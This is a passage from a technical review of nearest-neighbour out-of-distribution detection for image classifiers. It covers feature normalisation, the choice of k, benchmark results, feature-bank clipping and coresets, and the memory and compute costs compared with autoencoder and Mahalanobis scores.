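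Work from 2026 does not report a general solution for VAEs either. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that the usual fixes all use one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood, and proposes keeping many of the model's internal values instead. However, its method is for batches of inputs and a different kind of model. Kim and Yoon write that existing likelihood-based scores often degrade either when the OOD data have less entropy than the training data or when they have more.

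Kim and Yoon's own method, which uses a normalising flow, handled both cases across ten pairs of datasets. It stores feature vectors of the training images from a separate pretrained network and finds the one most similar to the test image's vector. The lower the similarity, the more noise it adds to the test image before the flow scores it. The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, in which case the test image affects the score only through its similarity to its nearest stored neighbour.

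## Nearest-neighbour distance in a latent space

A simpler detector than Kim and Yoon's leaves out the probability model and scores each input by its distance to stored training vectors. Sun and colleagues did this in 2022 with the features of image classifiers, and later benchmarks usually test their version.

### The algorithm

The method starts from an ordinary trained classifier and does not change it. The user runs every training image through the network once and keeps $\phi(x)$, the output of the last layer before the class decision. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, this is a vector of 2,048 numbers. Dividing the vector by its length gives

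$$z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x)\rVert},$$

which lies on a sphere of radius one. The feature bank consists of these unit vectors.

For a test image, the detector computes a unit vector in the same way, measures its distance to all $n$ stored vectors, sorts the distances and takes the $k$-th smallest, $r_k$. It flags the image if $r_k$ exceeds the threshold. The squared distance between two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ is $2-2\cos\theta$, so the score depends only on angles and lies between 0 and 2.

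A small example has five stored vectors of two numbers each. The test vector (10, 10) comes from an ordinary image, and the test vector (−2, 2.1) comes from an unfamiliar one. Scaling the two test vectors to length one gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.69, 0.72).

| Stored vector | Scaled to length one | Distance from the ordinary input | Distance from the unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.14 | 1.49 |
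| (6, 8) | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.14 | 1.29 |
| (12, 5) | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.39 | 1.65 |
| (5, 12) | (0.38, 0.92) | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| (−3, 4) | (−0.60, 0.80) | 1.31 | 0.12 |

With $k=2$ the scores are 0.14 and 1.09, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts the ordinary input and flags the unfamiliar one. With $k=1$ they are 0.14 and 0.12, so the unfamiliar input looks slightly more normal than the ordinary one. The last stored vector, which is far from the other four, causes this error. It might come from a mislabelled or damaged training image. With $k=2$, the same error would require two such vectors close together.

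### Distance as an estimate of density

The $k$-th nearest-neighbour distance also gives an estimate of how densely the training data fill the space around a point. Take a ball around $z$ that is small enough for the density $p$ to be roughly constant inside it. The probability that a training vector falls in the ball is then about $p(z)$ times the ball's volume $V$. If the ball just reaches the $k$-th neighbour, it contains $k$ of the $n$ stored vectors, a fraction of $k/n$. Setting the two equal gives

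$$\hat p(z)=\frac{k}{n\,V(r_k)} .$$

In a flat space of $m$ dimensions, the volume is proportional to $r_k^m$. Unit vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer, so Sun and colleagues use $V = c\,r_k^{m-1}$ with a constant $c$. Since $k$, $n$, $m$ and $c$ are the same for every input, a larger distance means a lower estimated density, and ranking inputs by distance is equivalent to ranking them by this estimate.

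In the two-dimensional example, the sphere is a circle and the "volume" is the length of an arc. With $k=2$, the arc around the ordinary input is 0.28 long, so the estimated density is $2/(5\times 0.28)\approx 1.4$. The arc around the unfamiliar input is 2.31 long, so the estimated density is about 0.17, close to the 0.16 expected if vectors were spread evenly around the circle.

The density values mean little for real networks. With 2,048 features, the distance is raised to the power 2,047, so a 1% larger distance lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 700 million. A detector needs only the ranking, which this sensitivity does not change.

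The nearest-neighbour score thus ranks inputs by an estimated density, as a VAE's likelihood does. The VAE's likelihood covers every pixel, and Havtorn and colleagues found that low-level detail dominates it. The nearest-neighbour score instead estimates density over features that a network learned for telling classes apart. Sun and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.5% with an ordinarily trained classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs against SVHN house numbers, the pair on which VAE likelihoods do worse than chance.

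### Choosing k

A small $k$ makes the estimate noisy because it rests on few examples, while a large $k$ widens the ball until it averages over regions of different density. The error bound that Sun and colleagues take from earlier work has a term for each problem, $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the noise and the $(m-1)$-th root of $k/n$ for the averaging. With $k=1{,}000$, a million stored vectors and 2,048 features, the noise term is 0.03 but the averaging term is 0.997, close to its maximum of 1. The bound is therefore of little use for choosing $k$ in so many dimensions, and people choose it by experiment.

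Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet vectors, they chose 10. ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with roughly 1,000 training images per class, so a $k$ of 1,000 is about the size of one class. Averaging the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours worked about as well as using the distance to the $k$-th alone.

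A $k$ this large could cause trouble when some classes are rare. If a class has only 50 training images, the 200th neighbour of a new member must come from another class. The distance will then be large, and the detector may flag ordinary members of the rare class.

Rainey and colleagues compared $k=1$, 10 and 100 on their radar classifiers. All three settings flagged every photograph of a small object and every image of pure noise, so $k$ made no difference for inputs very unlike the training data. Real radar images differ more subtly from the simulated training images, and $k=100$ flagged fewer of them than $k=1$ in all eight combinations of network and dataset. One network flagged 15.8% of the images at the lower elevation with $k=1$ and 9.0% with $k=100$. Rainey and colleagues do not consider the differences significant and attribute them to the steadier estimate at larger $k$. But a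 steadier estimate alone would not explain why all eight rates fell. The larger $k$ seems to have made the detector somewhat more tolerant of mild shifts.

### The results of 2022

Sun and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour distance with a method that fits a normal distribution to each class and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest one. They tested both on features from ordinary training, which trains the network to predict the right labels, and from supervised contrastive training, which acts directly on the features to draw images of the same class together and push different classes apart.

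The table gives FPR95, here the percentage of OOD images that the detector accepts. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over five OOD datasets and the ImageNet figures over four. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the vision transformer, a different type of network, with ordinary training.

| Training data and network | Nearest neighbour | Gaussian distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 29.15 | 37.94 |
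| CIFAR-10, contrastive training | 11.07 | 16.52 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 54.68 | 87.43 |
| ImageNet, contrastive training | 38.47 | 63.24 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 38.02 | 63.18 |

Nearest-neighbour distance has the lower average in every row, but with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the Gaussian distance was better on three of the five datasets. For example, it accepted 9.24% of the house numbers, against 27.97% for nearest-neighbour distance. Its average was higher because it accepted far more images from the two collections of scenes, 67.73% against 18.50% on LSUN and 83.50% against 47.84% on Places365.

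On ImageNet with ordinary training, nearest-neighbour distance had no clear lead over the older method of Liang and colleagues. Its FPR95 was slightly better, at 54.68% against 56.48%, but its AUROC was slightly worse, at 84.37% against 85.41%. It had a large lead over other detectors only with contrastive features, and even then its FPR95 on images of textures rose from 10.90% to 15.55%. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive network also trained for longer than the ordinary one, with 500 passes through the data against 100, so the choice of objective may not account for the whole gain.

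How a detector uses the distances also matters. The local outlier factor, an older score that also starts from nearest-neighbour distances, had an FPR95 of 40.06% on the same contrastive CIFAR-10 features, against 11.07% for the plain distance.

These figures were strong in 2022, but other detectors have since improved on them. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) report an FPR95 of 17.02% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on four common ImageNet test sets. Their detector combines the classifier's outputs with statistics of its internal activations.

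### Why the vectors need unit length

Scaling the vectors had a larger effect than anything in the table. When Sun and colleagues left it out for the contrastive ImageNet network, FPR95 rose by 61.05 points to about 99.5%. A detector that flagged 5% of all inputs at random would reach 95%, so without scaling, the distance ranked many unfamiliar images as more normal than ordinary ones.

Ordinary images tend to produce longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones. Two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions, while a short vector is never very far from anything because it lies near the origin.

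Suppose a stored vector is (8, 6), which has length 10. An ordinary test vector (20, 15) points in the same direction but is 15 units away because it is longer. An unfamiliar vector (1.2, −1.6) is at a right angle to the stored one but only 10.2 units away, because its length is only 2. Unscaled distance therefore wrongly ranks the ordinary input as the more unfamiliar of the two. When all three vectors are scaled to length 1, the distances become 0 for the ordinary input and 1.41 for the unfamiliar one.

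The scaling removes each vector's length, which could help detect unfamiliar images if their vectors are shorter. A detector could use length separately, and scores computed from a classifier's raw outputs do so to some extent.

### The same scaling for Gaussian distances

The length of the feature vectors may partly explain the Gaussian distance's poor results. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that the ordinary Mahalanobis score often follows vector length, so it misses unfamiliar images with short vectors. The paper scales the features to unit length before fitting the Gaussians, which also brings their distribution closer to normal. With this change alone, the Gaussian distance beat nearest-neighbour distance in every case the paper considers.

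A benchmark from September 2026 supports this. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". These images are very hard to detect because human annotators had accepted each one as a member of some ImageNet class. The table shows FPR95, in percent, for five of the 21 detectors and all eight networks. The class-mean score uses the angle between the test vector and the average vector of the closest class. The last column is the softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel.

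| Network | Nearest neighbour | Class mean | Gaussian | Gaussian, unit length | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 91.5 | 86.1 | 91.0 | 82.3 | 85.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 85.5 | 80.8 | 84.6 | 76.5 | 78.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.4 | 76.8 | 79.7 | 70.7 | 78.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 78.6 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 68.2 | 77.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 78.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 76.0 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 79.1 |
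| EVA02-L | 75.3 | 67.9 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 70.5 |
| DINOv3-7B | 84.0 | 67.5 | 93.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 |

Nearest-neighbour distance does worse than the unit-length Gaussian distance on all eight networks, by 6 to 15 points. It beats the plain Gaussian distance only on DINOv3-7B, and the softmax baseline only on DINOv2-g. Rozumnyi and colleagues estimate that the sampling error of a single figure is under 4 points with 655 images.

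The comparison with class means is more surprising, because 1,000 averages did better on every network than a bank of over a million vectors. Label errors may be part of the reason. If the validation set contains fish labelled as rays, the training set presumably does too, and the feature bank then holds vectors much like those of the images the detector should flag. A few such errors have little effect on an average over a whole class. Rozumnyi and colleagues do not test this explanation. Results on such near misses are also weak evidence of how well the detectors would find images clearly unlike the training data.

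### Searching among autoencoder codes

All of these networks are classifiers or have a classifier on top. The accuracy figures above do not apply to the method that Denouden and colleagues criticised in 2018, which searched for neighbours among the codes of an autoencoder. The results depend heavily on the features, as the gap between ordinary and contrastive training shows, and an autoencoder learns its features for a different purpose.

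Nearest-neighbour distance depends on the scale of the code, which autoencoder training does not fix. Suppose two stored codes are (1, 0) and (0, 2) and a test code is (0, 0). The nearest neighbour is (1, 0), at distance 1. If the encoder multiplies the first number by 3 and the decoder divides it by 3, the reconstructions and training error stay the same, but the first stored code becomes (3, 0) and the nearest neighbour is now (0, 2). The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because its covariance matrix corrects for such rescaling. The hybrid score of Denouden and colleagues has this advantage, though they do not mention it.

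For the autoencoder on the diagonal, from the section on reconstruction error, nearest-neighbour distance between codes detects the far point (100, 100), whose code is 140 away from the nearest training code. Reconstruction error misses this point. The near point (1, 0) has a large reconstruction error, but its nearest-neighbour distance is zero because it shares its code with a training point. Each score detects a kind of outlier that the other misses, which is a good reason to combine them.

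Scaling codes to unit length would be a mistake here because each code has only one number. Every positive code would become 1, making the outlier at (100, 100) indistinguishable from the training data. Codes with more numbers would lose less information, but scaling would still hide an outlier whose code lies farther out in the same direction as the training codes.

*Combining KNN with AutoEncoder for Outlier Detection* introduces a nearest-neighbour autoencoder because nearest-neighbour search often fails on raw high-dimensional data and an ordinary autoencoder does not preserve which points are close to each other. The new autoencoder learns codes that keep the original proximities in far fewer dimensions. The outlier score combines the distances to the $k$ nearest codes with the reconstruction errors. On five real datasets, this method did much better than nearest-neighbour distance alone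 or an autoencoder's reconstruction error alone. Because the method changes both the codes and the score, this result does not show how well nearest-neighbour distance works on the codes of an ordinary autoencoder.

### Features of large pretrained models

The nearest-neighbour search can also use features from large networks pretrained on other data. Like autoencoder codes, the features of DINOv2 and DINOv3 are learned without labels, in this case from huge collections of images. Rozumnyi and colleagues left both networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top.

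Nearest-neighbour distance gained little from them. Its FPR95 was 76.0% with DINOv2, about the same as with the best of the networks trained on labels, and 84.0% with DINOv3. Yet DINOv3 gave the lowest FPR95 across all eight networks and 21 detectors, 64.4%, when used with a relative version of the unit-length Gaussian distance. This version subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. The features evidently contain information about these images that nearest-neighbour distance does not capture.

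The method has done better in driving scenes, where the detector has to mark the unfamiliar part of an image, such as an animal on the road. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2023) found that nearest-neighbour search gave state-of-the-art results on three such benchmarks without training on any anomalies. Transformer networks produced much better features than convolutional ones. Galesso and colleagues attribute this partly to transformers processing an image through several parallel "heads", and they transferred some of the benefit to convolutional networks.

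### Near and far outliers, architecture and training

How well the method compares with other detectors depends a good deal on how different the outliers are from the training data. *RankOOD* (2025) reports AUROCs for nearest-neighbour distance and the softmax baseline on test sets that benchmarks usually pair with ImageNet. Nearest-neighbour distance averaged 93.16% on the "far" sets, against 90.13% for the baseline, but 81.57% against 83.34% on the "near" sets, whose images more closely resemble ImageNet classes. It did best on textures, at 95.29%, and had also done well on them in 2022.

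Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes. Nearest-neighbour distance reached an average AUROC of 87.93%, and they list it among the methods that are more robust to modern training with heavy augmentation and regularisation. Such training changes the size and pattern of the activations, which worsens the performance of detectors that rely on those patterns. SCALE, one such detector, had the best average rank, but its performance varied widely between networks. The match between detector and network explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone.

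Nearest-neighbour distance is also better than the softmax baseline at separating OOD images from ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. The baseline's AUROC fell from 90.72% when the ordinary images were correctly classified to 67.70% when they were misclassified, while that of nearest-neighbour distance fell only from 89.13% to 83.96%. But nearest-neighbour distance is a poor guide to whether the classifier is right. Its AUROC for detecting misclassified images was 63.15%, against 84.75% for the baseline.

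Which score works best also depends on the classifier's architecture. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares 22 scores, including NNGuide, which combines nearest-neighbour distance with the classifier's own confidence, but does not test plain nearest-neighbour distance. On convolutional networks, NNGuide was often among the best scores for both near and far outliers, and in general scores based on the geometry of the features did relatively better as the outliers became more distant. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how badly a low-dimensional subspace reconstructs the feature vector, which is a reconstruction error computed on a classifier's features instead of on pixels.

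Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these changes to how tightly the features of each class cluster, and use measurements of this clustering to predict which detectors will suit a new network. The predictions worked well from one small convolutional network to another, but on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers they were about as good as a random shortlist of the same size. Testing is therefore still the only dependable way to find out whether nearest-neighbour distance suits a given network.

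### Improving the feature bank

Some recent work corrects the stored vectors without changing the search. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that most training vectors lie near a common centre but some lie far from it. These extreme vectors are, on average, closer to near outliers than to ordinary test images, so they lower the scores of the inputs that are already hardest to detect.

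Their remedy is to clip the bank. For each feature $j$, they compute the mean $\mu_j$ over the training set and a boundary $d_j$, set so that a chosen percentage of the stored values lie within $d_j$ of the mean. A stored value outside this range moves to the edge of it:

$$z^{*}_{ij} = \min\big(\max(z_{ij},\ \mu_j-d_j),\ \mu_j+d_j\big).$$

Applying this to the scaled vectors in the five-vector example corrects the error at $k=1$. The mean of the first feature is 0.42. A boundary 0.50 from the mean leaves four of the five values inside and moves the stray vector's value from −0.60 to −0.08. The stray vector's distance from the unfamiliar input then rises from 0.12 to 0.61, while the ordinary input's score stays at 0.14.

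On ImageNet, clipping lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance by 5.65 points on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and did not raise it on textures. Liu and colleagues present iNaturalist as a near dataset, but Krumpl and colleagues and *RankOOD* classify it as far. The gain is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that clipping helps with very close outliers, such as the mislabelled images of Rozumnyi and colleagues. Clipping could also hurt a small class whose vectors are naturally far from the centre, because it moves stored examples away from where new members of the class will appear.

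Clipping can also help earlier, inside the network. Sun and colleagues capped unusually high activations, which unfamiliar images sometimes produce, before computing the distance. FPR95 for the contrastive ImageNet network fell from 38.47% to 26.45%. Many convolutional networks end with a grid of activations for each feature and keep only the average over the grid, so the stored vectors lack the peak value and the spread. *Catalyst*, by Hassan and colleagues, caps these statistics, adds them up and multiplies an existing score by the total. The researchers report a significant improvement for nearest-neighbour distance and for scores based on the classifier's output. For separating CIFAR-10 from the similar CIFAR-100, however, *Catalyst* improved only marginally on the best earlier method. They attribute this to the similarity between the two datasets' features.

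## Memory and computing time per input

Denouden and colleagues called nearest-neighbour search impractical without saying how much memory or time it takes. Both are easy to estimate, since memory depends on how many numbers a detector stores and time largely on how many multiply-adds it performs. A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition, and these operations make up nearly all of a neural network's computation.

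### Cost formulas

Exact nearest-neighbour search takes $m$ multiply-adds for each of the $n$ stored vectors. Finding the $k$-th smallest distance adds little computing time, and Sun and colleagues found that values of $k$ below about 1,000 hardly affected speed.

For the other scores, let $W_f$ and $W_g$ be the number of weights in the encoder and decoder, and $C_f$ and $C_g$ the number of multiply-adds in one pass through each. $K$ is the number of sampled codes, $T$ is the number of gradient steps, and $c$ is the number of classes. The last two columns apply the formulas to CIFAR-10, storing each number in four bytes. The VAE uses the layers that Xiao and colleagues list. The plain autoencoder has the same layout but outputs one value for each colour of each pixel.

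| Score | Numbers stored | Multiply-adds per input | CIFAR-10 memory | CIFAR-10 multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, exact search | $nm$ | $nm$ | 102 MB | 26 million |
| Mahalanobis distance, shared covariance | $m^2+cm$ | $m^2+cm$ | 1.1 MB | 0.3 million |
| Reconstruction error, plain autoencoder | $W_f+W_g$ | $C_f+C_g$ | 8.5 MB | 36 million |
| VAE with $K$ sampled codes | $W_f+W_g$ | $C_f+KC_g$ | 13 MB | 237 million ($K=1$), 22 billion ($K=100$) |
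| VAE, KL term alone | $W_f$ | $C_f$ | 5.9 MB | 18 million |
| Likelihood regret | $W_f+W_g$ | $T(3C_f+2C_g)$ | 13 MB | 49 billion ($T=100$) |

The top two rows leave out the network that computes the vector, because a classifier that is already running supplies the vector without extra memory or computing time. The likelihood regret row leaves out the two likelihood estimates that the score also needs.

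On CIFAR-10, searching the whole feature bank takes less arithmetic than one pass through a small autoencoder but needs about twelve times as much memory.

The VAE's decoder needs twelve times as much computation as its encoder, mainly because its output is categorical. The layer that produces 256 probabilities for each of the 3,072 values in an image accounts for 201 million of the decoder's 219 million multiply-adds. A decoder that outputs one number per value needs 18 million. The choice of output distribution therefore affects how much computation a VAE needs as well as its accuracy.

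Likelihood regret takes a lot of computation because it refits the encoder to every input. Each gradient step runs both networks forwards and then backwards. In the backward pass, the gradients of the activations take about as much computation as the forward pass, and those of the weights take as much again. A step therefore takes $3C_f$ for the encoder and $2C_g$ for the decoder, which stays fixed and needs only the activation gradients. The variant that adjusts only the mean and standard deviation of the code skips the encoder, but Xiao and colleagues ran it for 300 steps instead of 100, which comes to 131 billion multiply-adds, nearly three times as many as refitting the encoder.

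### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the ResNet-18 classifier that Sun and colleagues used gives each a vector of 512 numbers. ImageNet has 1,281,167 images, and ResNet-50 gives each 2,048 numbers. The bank then takes

$$1{,}281{,}167 \times 2{,}048 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 10.5 \text{ GB},$$

and an exact search takes 2.6 billion multiply-adds. One pass of ResNet-50 over a 224-pixel image takes about 4 billion, so the search adds nearly two-thirds to the arithmetic.

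Sun and colleagues measured a somewhat smaller increase of 49%, from 7.04 milliseconds per image for scores that use only the classifier's output to 10.47 for nearest-neighbour distance with the full bank. They used an exact index from FAISS, a library for nearest-neighbour search, but do not name the hardware.

Those 3.4 extra milliseconds probably depend on processing many images together. Searching for a single image means reading the whole 10.5 GB bank from memory. Doing that in 3.4 milliseconds would require about 3,000 GB per second, more than a typical graphics card of the time could deliver. A batch of a hundred images can share one reading of the bank, but a camera on a vehicle supplies one frame at a time, and a processor that reads 50 GB per second would need about a fifth of a second for each. For single inputs, memory speed can therefore limit the search more than arithmetic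 does.

The comparison also depends on whether the system already runs a classifier. If it does, nearest-neighbour distance adds only the search, while an autoencoder adds both an encoder and a decoder. If the system has no classifier, as with photographs of one intact machine part, nearest-neighbour search needs an encoder too. This can be the encoder of an autoencoder or a pretrained network, although a large pretrained network can easily require more computation than the search.

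### How much of the training set a detector needs

Denouden and colleagues write that the nearest-neighbour method must go through the training set for each new input. It searches a set of vectors, which can be much smaller than the inputs. An uncompressed 224-by-224-pixel colour image takes 150,528 bytes, while its ResNet-50 vector takes 8,192, about an eighteenth as much. The saving is a third for the smaller CIFAR-10 images, which take 3,072 bytes each and have vectors of 2,048 bytes.

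The objection to the memory and computing time of nearest-neighbour search is weakest for the experiments in the paper that raised it. Denouden and colleagues trained each autoencoder on roughly 5,000 images of one digit. With a 64-number code, which gave the hybrid score its best average, the stored codes would take 1.3 MB and a search 0.3 million multiply-adds, so a nearest-neighbour comparison would have been easy to run.

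The bank can hold just a subset of the vectors. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors, which take up about 105 MB, and scaled $k$ down to match.

| ImageNet network | Share of vectors kept | FPR95 | AUROC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training | 100% | 38.47% | 90.91% | 10.47 ms |
| Contrastive training | 1% | 39.18% | 90.55% | 7.04 ms |
| Ordinary training | 100% | 54.68% | 84.37% | 10.31 ms |
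| Ordinary training | 1% | 54.32% | 84.59% | 7.04 ms |

With 1% of the vectors, the search adds no measurable time, and FPR95 rises by 0.71 points on one network and falls by 0.36 on the other. The largest increase on a single OOD dataset is 1.42 points, on textures with the contrastive network. For ImageNet, these results come close to refuting the 2018 objection. Later work routinely uses reduced banks. *MahaVar* (2026), for example, runs its nearest-neighbour baseline on a subsample of the training features.

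ImageNet suits random sampling unusually well because its classes are large and of similar size. A 1% sample keeps about 13 vectors per class. If a class in another dataset has only 50 training images, a 1% sample has a 60% chance of keeping none of them, and the detector may then flag every new image of that class as out-of-distribution.

### Coresets

A coreset is a subset chosen to cover the data rather than drawn at random. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) uses one in PatchCore, a method for finding defects in manufactured products. PatchCore stores a vector for every small patch of every normal image, and bases an image's score on the patch that lies farthest from its nearest stored neighbour.

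Banks of patches grow quickly. The benchmark that Roth and colleagues use has about 240 normal training images per product. Dividing each image into a 28 by 28 grid of patches produces about 190,000 vectors, nearly four times as many as the CIFAR-10 bank holds. Each test image also has 784 patches, each needing its own search. With 1,024 numbers per vector, searching the full bank takes about 150 billion multiply-adds per image, close to sixty times as many as searching the whole ImageNet bank. The 2018 objection would be fair here if the full bank had to be searched.

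The ideal coreset $S$ of a given size keeps the worst-covered vector of the bank $B$ as close as possible to a selected one:

$$\min_{S\subset B}\;\max_{b\in B}\;\min_{s\in S}\lVert b-s\rVert .$$

Finding the optimal coreset is NP-hard, so PatchCore uses a greedy procedure that repeatedly adds the vector farthest from those already selected. Suppose the bank holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and the coreset can keep three of them. Starting from 0, the procedure adds 20 and then 4, which leaves no number more than 2 away from a selected one. With a random choice of three, 20 is left out half the time, and a new input at 20 would then appear to be at least 16 away from all normal data.

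If every vector in the bank is within a distance $r$ of the coreset chosen to cover it, replacing the bank with the coreset can raise an input's nearest-neighbour distance by at most $r$ and can never lower it. Random sampling does not guarantee such a bound, as noted in *LUMIN* (2026), but it requires no distance calculations and can be done in a single pass through the data.

The greedy procedure is slow. *LUMIN* gives its complexity as quadratic in the number of patches, which means 36 billion pairs for 190,000 patches. An implementation can avoid storing the distances for all pairs by storing only each vector's distance to its nearest selected vector. Keeping 1% of the vectors then requires computing about a hundredth of the distances, although that number still grows with the square of the bank's size. PatchCore also shortens the vectors during selection by random projection, which roughly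 preserves distances, and then stores the selected vectors at full length.

Unlike random sampling, greedy coreset selection favours isolated vectors, so it will almost certainly keep a mislabelled or damaged training image. It also thins crowded regions much more than sparse ones, so the $k$-th neighbour distance no longer reflects the density of the training data. PatchCore depends mainly on the single nearest neighbour, for which coverage matters more than density. A random sample seems better suited to a detector with a large $k$.

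### Smaller vectors and approximate search

Storing each number less precisely also shrinks the bank, without dropping any vectors. Using two bytes per number instead of four halves the ImageNet bank to 5.2 GB, and using one byte reduces it to 2.6 GB.

Product quantisation saves much more memory. Suppose it cuts each ImageNet vector into 64 pieces of 32 numbers. For each of the 64 positions, a clustering algorithm finds 256 typical pieces, and the bank stores only the index of the closest one, which fits in a byte. Each vector shrinks from 8,192 bytes to 64, and the whole bank to 82 MB, plus 2 MB for the typical pieces. The search also takes less computation. The detector first builds a table of squared distances from each piece of the input to the 256 typical pieces for its position, which takes about half a million multiply-adds. The squared distance to any stored vector is then the sum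 of 64 numbers from this table.

Product quantisation makes the distances slightly inaccurate because it replaces each piece of a stored vector with the nearest typical piece. The error matters most for near outliers, whose distances barely differ from those of ordinary inputs. Unlike a 1% random sample, which takes a similar amount of memory, product quantisation keeps an approximate version of every training example, including those from rare classes.

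Approximate search keeps the vectors unchanged but skips most comparisons. One common version sorts the ImageNet bank into 1,000 clusters in advance. It compares a new input with the cluster centres and then searches only the 10 nearest clusters, which hold about 12,800 vectors. This takes 28 million multiply-adds instead of 2.6 billion. It saves no memory, since the whole bank must stay available.

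The approximate search can miss a true neighbour that lies just across a cluster boundary. The distance it returns is then too large, so at a fixed threshold these errors cause false alarms but not missed outliers. Setting the threshold with the same approximate search prevents some of the false alarms but makes the threshold looser.

Sun and colleagues cite approximate search as able to handle billions of images in milliseconds, but their own timings are for exact search. Approximate search may not be worth using for small banks. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, tried FAISS on MNIST, saw no speedup and went back to comparing every vector.

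### The Gaussian alternative

The size of a Gaussian summary does not depend on $n$. For ImageNet, one covariance matrix shared by all classes has $2{,}048^2$ entries and takes 17 MB, and the 1,000 class means take another 8 MB. A separate matrix for each class would take 17 GB, more than the bank it replaces. Storing half of each symmetric matrix would reduce this to 8.4 GB. But each class's matrix would be fitted to about 1,280 vectors of 2,048 numbers, so it would have no inverse and would need correction before use.

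With a shared matrix, the computing time is also negligible. When $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ is factored as $A^{\top}A$, the Mahalanobis distance from $z$ to a class mean $\mu_c$ equals the Euclidean distance between $Az$ and $A\mu_c$. The detector can compute every $A\mu_c$ in advance, so each input requires only one multiplication by $A$ and 1,000 Euclidean distances. Together these take 6.2 million multiply-adds, under 0.2% of a ResNet-50 pass.

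In the ImageNet comparison by Sun and colleagues, Mahalanobis scoring took 35.83 milliseconds per image, more than three times as long as searching the full bank. The version for the contrastive network took 28.31 milliseconds. They describe that version as fitting a Gaussian to each class, which could mean a separate covariance matrix for each class or separate means with one shared matrix. They do not specify which covariance they used for the 35.83-millisecond result. Separate matrices would explain the slow scoring, since they require 4.2 billion multiply-adds per image, but a program that multiplies by a shared matrix once for every class does just as much work.

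The 35.83 milliseconds may also include steps other than computing the distance. According to Lindner and colleagues, the original Mahalanobis detector combined several layers of the network and slightly altered each input before scoring it, which takes extra passes through the network. They left out the alteration because of the computation it requires.

Other timings also suggest that the slowness came from the implementation. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) uses class means with a shared covariance, fitted to 15,000 images, and describes the added time per query as negligible. Liu and colleagues report total processing times for five OOD datasets with ImageNet as training data, again without naming the hardware. Their Gaussian detector took 75 seconds and nearest-neighbour distance took 258 seconds, the reverse of the order that Sun and colleagues found. Their improvement,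 clipping the bank, added only 4.5 seconds to the nearest-neighbour total. Published times for the two scores depend so much on the code that operation counts are a better guide.

### Measured times

According to *COMBOOD* (2026), research has largely neglected inference time, although it is often crucial in applications. Papers that report times measure different things. *COMBOOD* runs two detectors in parallel and counts only the slower one's time, which gives the correct delay but leaves out the extra hardware.

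Xiao and colleagues report that likelihood regret takes less than 0.3 seconds per image, about the same as they report for estimating the likelihood alone. These times are inconsistent, because likelihood regret needs one likelihood estimate before the gradient steps and another after them, so it should take more than twice as long as a single estimate. They may have timed the gradient steps separately, or used fewer sampled codes. A time of 0.3 seconds is about thirty times as long as Sun and colleagues needed to classify an ImageNet photograph and search the full bank, even though Xiao and colleagues' images were only 32 pixels wide.

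Lindner and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison because they ran about twenty scores on the same machine, with an NVIDIA RTX 5080 graphics card. They were studying canonicalization, which means undoing a rotation or other distortion of an input before classifying it. Their method tries many transformations of each input and keeps the one with the lowest OOD score, so the times below include many score computations per input. The baseline score uses only the classifier's outputs.

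| Data | Baseline time per input | Nearest neighbour, relative time | Mahalanobis, relative time | Model size | Model and feature bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.89 ms | 1.26 | 1.05 | 18.7 MB | 229.7 MB |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 0.90 ms | 1.21 | 1.40 | 18.8 MB | 217.1 MB |
| TU Berlin (sketches) | 5.82 ms | 1.06 | 1.03 | 9.6 MB | 40.8 MB |
| ModelNet10 (3D shapes) | 35.84 ms | 1.04 | 1.05 | 5.6 MB | 12.6 MB |

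Nearest-neighbour search added about 25% to the computing time when the classifier was very fast and about 5% when it was slow. On a subset of ImageNet, a version that considers only neighbours from the predicted class added less than 5%. This version could do less work than an ordinary search, but the code computes all the distances and then discards those to other classes, so it was slower on MNIST, at 1.32 times the baseline.

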